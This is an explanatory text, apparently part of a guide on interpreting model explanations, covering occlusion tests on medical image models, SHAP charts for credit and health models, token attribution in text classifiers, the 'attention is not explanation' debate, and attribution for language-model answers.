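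The test takes a few runs of the model. The reader covers the lead, runs the model again, and repeats this with a patch of equal size and shape somewhere else. The output should be recorded as a number, because a yes or no can hide a large change. The position of the second patch also matters. Lotfinia and colleagues found that a mask in a far corner changed 5.6 per cent of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers, while a mask at a comparable anatomical position, often the mirror image on the other side of the chest, changed 15.3 per cent. Comparing the marked region with the corner therefore made it look more distinctive than it was.

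The fill used to hide a region can also affect the result. For CheXagent, a model specialised in chest X-rays, Sadanandan and Behzadan compared hiding the radiologist's box with hiding a random region of the same size. On one dataset, hiding the box had an extra effect of 0.57 with a grey fill and 0.69 with a blurred one. On another dataset, the extra effect was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. A region may be decisive on one hospital's images but not on another's, so the test needs repeating on the images the model will be used on.

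If covering the lead lowers the urgency score and covering the comparison patch doesn't, the model depends on something at that spot. Editing out the lead while leaving the tissue behind it intact, much as Xiong and colleagues edited out diseases, narrows down what that is. If the score doesn't change, the lead may be irrelevant, or the pacemaker's battery case may carry the same information, in which case both have to be removed together. Covering a few dark regions is also useful, because a black baseline, a discarded negative value or a colour scale stretched by one extreme pixel can each leave a region dark that the model depends on.

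## Reading the contributions of table columns

Bar charts of column contributions avoid two difficulties with heatmaps, because each bar belongs to a named column and its direction shows whether that column raised or lowered the output. But the bars are often in a unit few people use, and columns can overlap or interact in ways that a single bar can't show.

### One chart, line by line

The usual chart for a single case is a waterfall chart, in which each bar begins where the previous one ended. Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, explain that the chart starts at the model's average output, takes the bars in order of size and ends at the output for the case. If the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome, the bars are usually in log-odds. A log-odds value z corresponds to the probability

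p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

so 0 means 50 per cent, positive values mean more and negative values less. Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, give the same formula for logistic regression, which still dominates the modelling of default risk.

Suppose a lender's model predicts whether an applicant will default, using the share of available credit she has drawn, her late payments, her income and her tenure (the time she has spent in her job). Her chart might contain these lines:

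| Line of the chart | Contribution | Running log-odds | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | | −1.0 | 26.9% |
| Credit use | +1.2 | 0.2 | 55.0% |
| Late payments | +0.9 | 1.1 | 75.0% |
| Income | −0.5 | 0.6 | 64.6% |
| Tenure | −0.1 | 0.5 | 62.2% |

The model estimates her risk at about 62 per cent. Without the +0.9 for late payments, the log-odds fall to −0.4 and the probability to 40 per cent, so this bar adds about 22 percentage points. For an applicant whose other lines already add up to 3.0, a probability of 95.3 per cent, the same +0.9 raises the probability to 98.0 per cent, an increase of less than 3 points. The two bars are equally long because each multiplies the odds, p/(1−p), by the same factor, e^0.9 or about 2.5, but the number of percentage points a bar adds depends on the rest of the chart.

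For the same reason, the last column of the table is a poor guide to how much each line contributes. Late payments seem to add 20 points there, from 55 to 75 per cent, but only because they come second; they would add 22 if they came last. The order of the bars is a display choice and doesn't affect the contributions in log-odds.

The base value is the average of the log-odds, and converting it to a probability doesn't give the average probability. For example, two applicants with log-odds of −3 and 1 have an average of −1, which converts to 26.9 per cent, but their own probabilities are 4.7 and 73.1 per cent, which average 38.9 per cent. A reader who takes the base value on the first line of the chart for the lender's typical default rate may misjudge that rate badly.

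Subtracting a bar from the prediction also doesn't show what the model would predict without the thing the bar is named after. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives the SHAP score of a column in a linear model as the column's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average, at least in the version of SHAP that most software uses. If each late payment adds 0.3 to the log-odds, the average applicant has one and this applicant has four, her score is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. Subtracting that score gives the prediction for someone with one late payment. With no late payments, her log-odds would fall by 1.2 and her predicted probability would be 33 per cent. In a model with interactions, even changing her value to the average can shift the prediction by an amount different from the length of the bar.

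A column can have a long bar even when its value is zero. One of Lin and Fukuyama's charts shows why a model predicts that a certain person earns less than $50,000 a year. The chart ends at −6.75, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.1 per cent of earning more. By far the longest bar is for capital gains, of which this person had none. The bar is long because the chart compares this person with an average that includes people who sold shares or property at a profit.

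Many programs also merge the shortest bars into one called "other features". If that bar is short, the columns in it may all be unimportant, or many positive and negative contributions may cancel out.

As with heatmaps, a model with more than two outcomes needs a separate chart for each outcome. Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* that any method that extends Shapley's conditions to several outputs at once must score each output separately. If a chart for such a model has only one bar per column, someone must have dropped or combined scores.

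### Averages over many cases

Charts of which columns a lender's model relies on overall usually show each column's average absolute score, because positive and negative scores cancel in a signed average. For example, a column that adds 1 to the log-odds for half the applicants and subtracts 1 for the rest has a signed average of 0 but an average absolute score of 1.

If the columns are independent, each column's SHAP scores average 0 over the data that define the base value, because the scores measure departures from the average prediction for those data. A signed average is more useful for a subgroup. If the scores for late payments average +0.7 among rejected applicants, late payments raised that group's predicted risk compared with applicants in general.

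The absolute average can also understate the importance of rare events. If a past bankruptcy raises the log-odds by 5 and one applicant in a hundred has one, the score is 4.95 for that applicant and −0.05 for the other 99, so the absolute average is about 0.099. A column that moves every applicant's log-odds by 0.1 ranks higher, even though it will hardly ever change a decision and a bankruptcy nearly always will.

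Some importance charts show measures other than SHAP scores. XGBoost, a popular program that builds a model from many small decision trees, has three of its own, which Schwartz and colleagues describe. Gain measures how much a column improved the model's fit during training, cover measures how many training rows its splits affected, and frequency measures how often the trees used it. None of the three shows whether a high value in the column raises or lowers the prediction.

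Adding a sign to an importance chart is hard because a column's influence may have no single direction. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, therefore report size and direction separately. They rank the columns by average absolute SHAP score and keep the top few. Then they put all the variables on a common scale and fit a linear regression to the model's outputs, using only those columns. The SHAP average gives the size of a column's influence, and the regression coefficient gives its direction, if it has one.

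They prove that the two can come apart completely, and a small insurance model shows how. Let expected claims be

f = 3x₁² + x₂,

where x₁ is −1 for young drivers, 0 for middle-aged and 1 for old, in equal numbers, and x₂ is −1 for low and 1 for high mileage, also in equal numbers and independent of age. The SHAP score for age is +1 for young and old drivers and −2 for the middle-aged, with an absolute average of 1.33. For mileage the absolute average is 1. Age is the more important column, but its regression coefficient is 0, since claims fall and then rise again.

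To warn readers when the coefficients have missed this, the φ-table reports fidelity, the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the regression reproduces. In the insurance example fidelity is only one third, because the regression reproduces none of the variation due to age. The table also reports how much the coefficients change when the analyst resamples the rows and refits the regression.

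It also has standard errors and p-values, which are easy to misread. They describe a summary of the fitted model, so a small p-value for income is evidence that the model's outputs follow income, but not that income affects default. Kim and colleagues also warn that the p-values are calculated with the choice of columns taken as given, so they leave out the uncertainty about which columns were chosen.

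A simpler remedy is to plot every case as a dot, placed by its SHAP score and coloured by the column's value. In the insurance example, the dots for young and old drivers would lie to the right of 0 and those for middle-aged drivers to the left, a pattern that neither average shows.

### Columns that carry the same information

When two columns are exact copies, regression coefficients have no unique values. Each version of SHAP gives unique scores, but the scores differ between versions. Suppose a model outputs its first column, f = x₁, and ignores the second, x₂, which is an exact copy. Both columns average 0 over the data and equal 1 in the case being explained, so there is 1 unit of output to divide between them.

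Interventional SHAP fills in an absent column with values from the data, regardless of what the other columns contain. If only x₂ is present, x₁ still averages 0, so adding x₂ doesn't change the expected output, and the scores are (1, 0). Conditional SHAP uses only values that fit the columns already present. If x₂ = 1, then x₁ must also be 1, so adding x₂ first raises the expected output from 0 to 1. Whichever column is added first is credited with the full increase of 1, and averaging over the two orders gives scores of (0.5, 0.5).

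The same thing happens to a lesser degree when columns are correlated but not exact copies. Chen and colleagues use the model f = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ and a row in which all three columns equal 1, where each column has a mean of 0. If the columns are independent, the interventional and conditional scores are both 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ instead follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.8, the interventional scores stay the same, but the conditional scores for x₂ and x₃ become 2.4 and 2.6. Both approach 2.5 as the correlation approaches 1.

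Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional way and used the interventional calculation as an approximation because it is much easier. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that the interventional calculation is the correct definition, and that a better estimate of the conditional averages would therefore make SHAP worse. They treat the model as a device whose inputs cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the world. Finding out what an input does then requires setting it by hand while the other inputs vary as they normally do. In the data, x₂ = 1 implies that x₁ = 1, but setting the model's second input to 1 changes nothing.

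Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, had also objected to giving credit to columns that the model never uses. People justify SHAP by a theorem that only one method meets certain conditions, but they regard that uniqueness as meaningless because there are many ways to turn a model into a game, and these give very different scores. They propose Baseline Shapley, which fills in absent columns from one chosen row.

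In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, which Janzing and colleagues also discuss, a model adds two independent columns, each equal to 1 or 2. Say the first equals 2 in 90 per cent of rows and the second in 50 per cent. For the input (2, 2), SHAP gives 0.1 to the first column and 0.5 to the second, although the formula treats them alike. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing and colleagues find it reasonable because the scores are supposed to account for a departure from the average, and 2 is further from the second column's average of 1.5 than from the first column's 1.9. Baseline Shapley gives each column 1 when the baseline row is (1, 1). The two sides disagree about whether a reader wants to compare the input with the average or with a single baseline row.

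Like other methods that mix the input with a baseline, interventional SHAP runs the model on combinations of values that may never occur, such as a 20-year-old applicant with 25 years in her job. Conditional SHAP avoids such rows but has to estimate how every group of columns depends on every other. Chen and colleagues made this estimation manageable for their linear models by assuming normal distributions.

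Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general. They call interventional scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data", and test each on a task that should suit it.

The first is a logistic regression that predicts default from LendingClub data, a public record of peer-to-peer loans. For each applicant, they ranked the columns by score and set up to ten of them to their averages, one by one. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This is expected, because in a linear model setting a column to its average lowers the log-odds by exactly its interventional score, so no other ranking could do better. The experiment therefore illustrates what the scores mean more than it tests them. It also doesn't show what an applicant could achieve in practice, because changing one column often changes others.

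The second task is to find genes that influence the response to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, simulated a response that depended on 40 of them, and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one of several correlated columns and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking by interventional scores, because a causal gene that the lasso had dropped could still get credit through correlated genes that the lasso had kept. But they got similar results by keeping interventional SHAP and replacing the lasso with an elastic net, a linear model that spreads weight over correlated columns. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

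The choice between interventional and conditional SHAP matters most for a column that the model's builders left out on purpose. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, without body mass index (BMI). Interventional SHAP gives BMI a score of 0, correctly, because the formula doesn't use it. Conditional SHAP gives BMI a nonzero score because it is correlated with waist circumference and the other columns. If a lender removes ethnicity from its model, the interventional score for ethnicity will always be 0, whether or not postcode has taken its place. A conditional score could reveal the connection, though it would not prove that the model uses postcode as a stand-in. Chen and colleagues point out that simply checking the correlations may work as well.

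| Version | Where the value of an absent column comes from | Scores for f = x₁ with x₂ a copy | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | Any row of the data | (1, 0) | Which inputs move the model away from its average output? |
| Conditional SHAP | Rows that match the columns already present | (0.5, 0.5) | How much does knowing each column reveal about the output? |
| Baseline Shapley | One chosen row, here (0, 0) | (1, 0) | Which inputs account for the difference from that row? |

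*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) is more critical, arguing that such explanations in general fail to serve their purpose because the game they solve doesn't match the uses people propose for them. It advises against them except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation. Chen and colleagues present their paper partly as a reply, but the two papers disagree less than this suggests, since explaining a lender's formula and searching for genes are both narrow settings with a clear question. The criticism applies fully to a chart that doesn't state which version produced it. If the documentation doesn't specify the version either, the interventional one is the better guess, because the standard Python package uses it by default for tree models when the user supplies background data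 (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*).

Whichever version of SHAP is used, a score of 0 doesn't mean that the model ignores a column. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, prove that a relevant column can score 0 while an irrelevant one does not. A small example shows how a relevant column can score 0. Suppose a model has two yes-or-no columns and outputs 1 for (1,1), 0 for (1,0) and (0,1), and 3 for (0,0), with all four rows equally common. For the input (1,1), each column lowers the expected output by 0.5 if it is added first and raises it by 0.5 if it is added second, so both score 0. Yet changing either one changes the output from 1 to 0. Because the columns are independent, interventional and conditional SHAP give the same scores, and the zeros come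 entirely from averaging over the two orders.

### Columns that belong together

Many models can't take a categorical column such as housing as a single input. Software replaces it with one column per category, which contains a 1 if the applicant is in that category and a 0 otherwise (one-hot coding). Each of these new columns then gets its own bar.

Suppose half the applicants own their home, 40 per cent rent and 10 per cent have other arrangements. Compared with owning, renting adds 0.5 to the log-odds of default and other arrangements add 1. A programmer can write this model in several ways. One gives the three columns weights of 0, 0.5 and 1. Another gives them −0.5, 0 and 0.5 and raises the constant term by 0.5. The predictions are identical for every applicant, but the interventional scores of a renter are not:

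| Column | Renter's value | Score with weights 0, 0.5, 1 | Score with weights −0.5, 0, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Renter | 1 | +0.30 | 0 |
| Other | 0 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Total | | +0.20 | +0.20 |

In the first chart, renting counts against her, while in the second, renting has no effect and not owning a home counts against her instead. Only the total for housing is the same in both charts, so that is the number to report. Her housing adds 0.2 to her log-odds, compared with the average applicant.

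For an importance chart, the analyst should first add the signed scores of the housing columns within each applicant's row, then take absolute values and average them. With the first set of weights, this gives housing an importance of 0.30. If the columns are charted separately, the renter column has an average absolute score of 0.24 and the column for other arrangements 0.18, so another column at 0.27 would rank above both even though it matters less than housing as a whole. Adding the two separate averages overstates housing's importance, giving 0.42.

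Calculating the scores column by column causes a further problem in models with interactions. Interventional SHAP evaluates the model on applicants who both own and rent, or who have no housing status. Treating the group as a single feature and switching all its columns together avoids this, but the result may differ from the sum of the separate scores. If the output is the product of three columns, all equal to 1, and the baseline is 0, each column scores 1/3. When the first two count as one feature, that feature scores 1/2 and the third column's score also rises to 1/2, although the column itself is unchanged. Günther and colleagues cite 2025 work by Hwang and colleagues on how sensitive SHAP explanations are to such choices of representation. A provider could exploit this sensitivity to make a column look less important.

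Grouping also helps with correlated columns. In the exact-copy example, the two columns together get 1 under both interventional and conditional SHAP. In the three-column example, x₂ and x₃ together get 5 under both, whatever their correlation. If three columns measure a borrower's debt in slightly different ways, and a reader only needs to know how much debt contributed, one bar for all three may avoid most of the disagreement between the two methods.

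### What a dependence plot shows

A dependence plot shows one column across many cases. The horizontal axis is the column's value, the vertical axis is its SHAP score, and each case is a dot. Günther and colleagues discuss a plot of age for a model that predicts heart disease. One 43-year-old patient has a score of −0.22 for age, most other patients of about 43 score between −0.3 and −0.1, and a 53-year-old patient scores 0. The dots rise from left to right. A doctor would naturally conclude that the model would put the first patient at higher risk if he were ten years older.

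That conclusion can be false. Günther and colleagues again found that scores for age rose with age among another patient and his 50 nearest neighbours in the data. But when they changed only this patient's age in the model's input, the predicted risk fell.

The plot contains no error. A prediction is the base value plus the scores of all the columns, and the plot shows only the score for age. When age changes, the other scores can change too. The neighbours who had exercise-induced angina (chest pain brought on by exertion) all had the same value in that column, but their scores for it ranged from 0.3 to 0.5. Something else was affecting these scores, and Günther and colleagues suggest it may have been age.

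A model with two yes-or-no columns and four equally common kinds of patient is enough to produce the reversal. The average prediction is 4.

| Patient | Prediction | Score for age | Score for angina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no angina | 0 | −1.75 | −2.25 |
| Older, no angina | 5 | +1.75 | −0.75 |
| Younger, angina | 6 | −0.25 | +2.25 |
| Older, angina | 5 | +0.25 | +0.75 |

Every older patient has a higher score for age than every younger one, so the dots rise. But if a younger patient with angina were older, the prediction would fall from 6 to 5. His score for age would rise by 0.5 and his score for angina would fall by 1.5.

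Vertical spread in a dependence plot suggests such interactions. Younger patients score −1.75 or −0.25 here, depending on angina, so the score for age doesn't depend on age alone. But a plot without spread can still mislead. If the doctor looks only at patients with angina, the plot shows one score for each age and still suggests the wrong direction for age's effect. The spread appears instead in the scores for angina, which are 2.25 for some of these patients and 0.75 for others.

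### When the plot matches the prediction

In an additive model, each SHAP score depends only on its own column, so changing a patient's age doesn't change the other scores. In a plot of SHAP score against age, the points lie on a single curve, and the change in score between two ages is exactly the change in the prediction. Conversely, if every score depends only on its own column, the model is additive.

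Few accurate models are additive everywhere, but a doctor may only need to know how the model behaves for patients like the one in front of her. Günther and colleagues therefore look at a region around that patient and measure, for each column, how much the SHAP scores vary among patients with the same value in that column. They prove that if this variance is at most ε for each of the d columns, some additive model matches the original in that region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. That additive model's curve for each column is the average SHAP score at each value.

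The bound includes the factor d² because the leftovers of different columns may all have the same sign and add up. Suppose there are ten columns, each with a leftover variance of 0.0004, so that scores typically stray by 0.02. The bound on the mean squared error is then 0.04, a typical error of 0.2, which could be as large as the effect the doctor is trying to read. In the other direction, if an additive model stays within ε of the original everywhere, including on the artificial combinations that SHAP evaluates, the leftover variance of every column is at most 4ε². The leftover variance has to be small for every column, so the tidy plot for patients with angina proves nothing, because the leftover variance is zero for age but large for angina.

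An average over a region can still hide a patient for whom the plot fails, so Günther and colleagues add a direct check. They propose an explanation card, which accompanies the scores and states which conclusions a reader may draw. For a SHAP explanation, the provider finds the patient's 50 nearest neighbours and draws the dependence plot for them alone, with a line through the dots. For each of these patients, the provider then varies the age over the range in the region, keeps all other columns fixed and records how the prediction changes. The provider shifts each resulting curve so that it passes through that patient's own dot, then draws two dotted lines, one along the highest values of all the curves and one along the lowest.

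In an additive model all the curves coincide, and so do the two dotted lines. The further apart the dotted lines are, the less a reader can learn about the prediction from the plot. For the two kinds of patient with angina in the table above, the scores for age rise from −0.25 to 0.25, but the envelope runs from −0.25 to 1.25 at the younger age and from −1.25 to 0.25 at the older. The envelope is three times as high as the rise in the scores, and it slopes down with age.

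How reliable the scores are depends on the region of the data as much as on the model. The misleading plot for age and the published example of a card with a narrow envelope came from the same model, a set of 100 small decision trees, applied to different patients. Another model, a forest of trees with no depth limit, did worse, with positive scores for age for some patients and negative scores for others of nearly the same age.

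The card's header states the region's limits, and "similar patients" can be a broad group. In the published example, the region covers men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160. A smaller region would probably give a narrower envelope but would cover fewer patients. The envelope also contains only the curves of patients in the sample. It shows what happens when only the age in the model's input is changed, whereas a real patient who gets ten years older will also have a lower maximum heart rate, which is another of the model's columns. Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether doctors who receive a card make fewer mistakes.

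If the envelope is wide for many of the cases that matter, the lender or hospital can train an additive model instead. Schwartz and colleagues did this with LendingClub data. They used SHAP to pick 10 columns from a large XGBoost model, a reduction of 88.5 per cent, and trained simpler models on them. One was an explainable boosting machine, an additive model that learns one curve per column from many small trees and can include terms for chosen pairs of columns. They report that the simpler models had accuracy comparable to the large model's. Without the pair terms, a plot of each curve shows exactly how the model's log-odds change with that column. Correlated columns remain a problem, because an additive model can divide an effect between two nearly identical columns in many ways that fit the data almost equally well.

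## Reading scores on words and tokens

An additive model may be good enough for a table with ten columns, but it suits a sentence poorly because a word's effect depends so much on its neighbours. "Good" counts in a film's favour in "a good film" and against it in "not a good film", but a text display still gives each word a single colour.

### From a sentence to coloured words

A tokeniser first cuts the sentence into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually stay whole, while a rarer one such as "unwatchable" might become "un", "watch" and "able". The model then looks up a vector for each token, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Gradient methods therefore produce a score for every number in every vector, and the software has to combine each token's scores into one, usually by adding them up or taking their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares).

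Suppose the vectors have only three numbers, and Integrated Gradients gives these scores for three tokens:

| Token | Scores within its vector | Sum | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | +1.2 | 0.71 |
| Second | 0.5, −0.4, −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.71 |
| Third | 0.5, −0.5, 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

According to the sums, the first token raised the output by 1.2, the second lowered it by 0.2 and the third had no net effect. A display based on norms colours all three alike. Sums also preserve completeness. Norms make more sense for plain gradients, where they give the rate at which the output changes when the token's vector moves in the most effective direction. But there may be no real word in that direction, so this norm measures how sensitive the model is at that position rather than what the word there contributed.

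The next step is to combine token scores into word scores. If "un" scores −0.9, "watch" +0.2 and "able" +0.1, the word scores −0.6 by addition, −0.2 by averaging and −0.9 if the program keeps only the score with the largest magnitude. Averaging makes rare words look weak, because the tokeniser cuts them into more pieces. A program that drops the signs before adding gets 1.2, twice the size of the true sum. If the program doesn't combine the scores at all, "watch" appears in pale red inside a word that counted heavily against the film.

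Adding is also wrong when the scores come from deleting tokens one at a time. Deleting "un" from "unwatchable" leaves "watchable", and deleting "watch" leaves "unable", so each score compares the original with a different word. Scoring the whole word by deletion requires deleting all three tokens together. LIME avoids the problem by switching whole words on and off. Some tokens aren't words, such as punctuation and the marker that many models place at the start of a text. A complete method gives these tokens a share of the total, so if the display hides them, the visible scores won't add up to that total.

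### Which output the colours refer to

As in a signed heatmap, a positive score only means that the word raised the chosen output. If red marks positive scores and blue marks negative ones, "charming" will probably be red when that output is "favourable" and blue when it is "unfavourable". With two classes and scores in log-odds, each word's score for one class is the exact negative of its score for the other.

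With more classes, the two displays are no longer mirror images, and the choice between raw scores and probabilities can change a word's colour. A news classifier might have the classes sport, business and politics, all starting with a raw score of 0 and so a probability of 33 per cent. The word "transfer" raises the raw score for business by 2 and for sport by 1. The probability of sport then falls to 24 per cent because business gained more. "Transfer" is therefore red in a display of the raw score for sport and blue in a display of its probability.

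### "Not good"

A sentiment model might output 0 for the empty text, −0.2 for "not", +0.9 for "good" and −0.8 for "not good". If "not" is added first, it moves the output from 0 to −0.2, and "good" then lowers it by another 0.6. If "good" is added first, it raises the output by 0.9, and "not" then lowers it by 1.7. The Shapley values are the averages over the two orders, −0.95 for "not" and +0.15 for "good", and they add up to −0.8. Removing one word at a time from "not good" gives scores of −1.7 for "not" and −0.6 for "good".

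"Good" is therefore faintly red in one display and clearly blue in the other, and both are correct. Deleting "good" raises the output from −0.8 to −0.2, as the removal score implies. The Shapley value averages this case with the one in which "not" is absent and "good" raises the output.

Neither pair of numbers shows that "not" reversed the meaning of "good". For that, a third number is needed, an interaction score. It is the output for both words, minus the output for each word alone, plus the output for neither:

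−0.8 − (−0.2) − 0.9 + 0 = −1.5.

"Not" alone lowers the output slightly (−0.2), "good" alone raises it (+0.9), and the combination lowers it by a further 1.5. As in the two-feature example, the Shapley value splits this interaction equally between the two words, while removal assigns all of it to each word.

Redundant words cause the opposite problem, as duplicated evidence does in an image. Suppose a review calls a film "dull" and "lifeless", and either word is enough to bring the output down to −1. Both score 0 when removed one at a time, so the display leaves the two most damning words in the review uncoloured. Their Shapley values are −0.5 each. But the same Shapley values also fit a model in which each word independently lowers the output by 0.5, and a model that reacts only when both words are present:

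| How the model treats the two words | Output for either word alone | Output for both | Shapley value of each | Score of each when removed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their effects add up | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | −1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |

A reader with only the Shapley display can't tell whether deleting "dull" would raise the output by 0.5, raise it by 1 or leave it unchanged. Redundant words also get paler as their number grows. With ten such words instead of two, each has a Shapley value of −0.1, although the verdict is no less certain.

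Displays rarely include interaction scores because there are too many of them. A 20-word sentence has 190 pairs of words, and each pair's score can depend on which other words are present. Pair scores also miss effects that need three words, as in "not very good". A reader who suspects that two words interact can run the model on four versions of the text: with both words, with each one alone, and with neither.

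### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights can be read without this arithmetic, because the model already computes them. In many text classifiers of the late 2010s, a recurrent network processed the text in both directions and produced one vector for each word. An attention layer gave each vector a weight, and the classifier based its prediction on the weighted average. The weights resemble shares of importance because they are never negative and sum to 1, but they sum to 1 even if no word in the text matters.

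Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, checked whether attention weights match other measures of importance. They ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. The average τ was between 0.35 and 0.47 on six of seven classification tasks, and about 0.1 on the seventh, which separates posts about hockey from posts about baseball. Rankings based on removing words agreed with attention about as weakly, but mostly agreed much better with the gradient rankings.

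The mismatch probably arose because a recurrent network mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector. A large weight on the vector at "good" may therefore reflect the "not" in front of it. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processes each word separately, τ rose to between 0.65 and 0.81.

In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights of trained models. One model gave a scathing film review a score of 0.01, with much of its attention on "waste". They found other weights that concentrated on "was" and produced the same score, and randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. They found such alternatives for many texts in every dataset. The main exception was a task of recognising diabetes in hospital records, where a few indicative words decide the positive cases and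 moving attention away from them did change the prediction. They concluded that it is misleading to present highly weighted words as responsible for a prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected mainly to the second experiment, because Jain and Wallace had set the weights by hand for one text at a time rather than training a model to produce them. The average film review in the data has 179 tokens. With 179 weights to adjust and only one output to hold steady, it is unsurprising that alternative weights exist. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention may provide an explanation even if it is not the only one.

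"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed harder tests of whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. One was to train a whole new model to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. This was possible, but the new weights usually stayed closer to the original ones than weights set by hand did. Another test made all the weights equal. This barely changed performance on the two news tasks (on one, F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.964 to 0.960), so attention contributed little there and those tasks can't settle the question.

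The test most favourable to attention used attention weights to guide a simple network that processes each word separately. The table gives that network's F1 score under four sets of weights.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Single sentences from film reviews | Whole film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
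| Taken from the original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from the model trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

Except on anaemia, the original weights are clearly better guides than the alternatives, so they aren't arbitrary. But the table shows only that attention finds words that help to predict the label, not that the original model based its prediction on them, which is what the reader of a coloured text wants to know.

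The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found attention's weak correlations with gradient and removal scores convincing. They also agreed that anyone who looks to attention for a single faithful account of a model should hesitate. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "explanation" means. If an explanation only has to be plausible to a person, the existence of other attention weights is no objection to using attention as one.

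*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that neither side has definitive theoretical support. The original evidence is also hard to apply to current systems, because most of it comes from classifiers with one attention layer, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out. A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own weights. LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small language model, has 16 layers with 32 heads each, which gives 512 sets of weights for every token. Anyone displaying them has to pick one set or average them.

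Averages can reflect patterns unrelated to meaning. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found that LLaMA-3.2-1B's attention to the token 100 positions back was 3.7 times its attention to the token 5 positions back. The token 100 positions back could be the first one in the text, and language models attend heavily to the first few tokens whatever they are.

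Dangal and Shakya also tested whether attention affects predictions in the way a coloured display implies. They increased four models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24 per cent. Predictions didn't improve in GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B, seemed to get worse in LLaMA-3.2-3B, and improved in some cases but worsened in others in OPT-1.3B, with roughly no net change. Yet prepositions clearly matter to OPT-1.3B's predictions, because replacing them usually hurt its prediction of a later word more than replacing the same number of content words did. Dangal and Shakya infer that these tokens contribute through what the network computes at their positions, not through the amount of attention they receive. The evidence is preliminary, because they ran the LLaMA models with only two random seeds and verified the increase in attention only over a distance of five tokens.

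Individual heads can be informative even when the average isn't. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) give an example in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, where they asked the language model Phi-3.5-mini about the shortest field goal in an American football match. One head attended to the three distances in the match report that the model then used in its answer, while two others attended to apparently unrelated words. Their method, AT2, learns one coefficient per head. It removes random parts of many training texts, records how much less likely the model's response becomes, and fits the coefficients to predict these drops. To score a passage in a new text, AT2 multiplies the attention the passage receives from each head by that head's coefficient and adds up the results. The paper reports that AT2 is about as accurate as methods that remove passages afresh for every text, and several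 times faster.

In practice, attention is useful if someone has calibrated it against the effect of removing text, or at least checked it that way. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) checks it for a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case, by deleting the sentences with the highest attention and seeing whether the prediction changes. Without such a check, an attention display gives at most a list of words to try removing.

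### Scores for text that a model writes

A classifier has one output per class, but a language model that answers a question produces a whole sequence of tokens. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks the next one. The usual target for attribution is the logarithm of the probability of the token it picked, or of the entire answer Y given the input X. The latter is a sum over the answer's tokens:

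log p(Y | X) = Σ log p(yₜ | X, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Suppose the answer is "21 yards", and the model gives "21" a probability of 0.8 and "yards" 0.95. Removing the sentence about field goals lowers the first probability to 0.04 and leaves the second unchanged. The sentence's score is the drop in the answer's log-probability, log(0.8/0.04), or about 3.0. A drop of 3.0 always means that the answer has become about 20 times less likely, whether its probability fell from 0.8 to 0.04 or from 0.008 to 0.0004. A positive score shows that the sentence made this answer more likely. It doesn't show whether the answer is true or what the model would write without the sentence, which might be another distance or a refusal to answer.

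A score for a long answer also reflects the answer's wording as well as its content. Phi-3.5-mini began its reply by repeating the player's name and most of the question before it gave the distance, so attributing the whole reply gives credit to the parts of the prompt that supplied this phrasing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues allow the target to be any span of the answer, such as the number alone, and treat everything before it as input.

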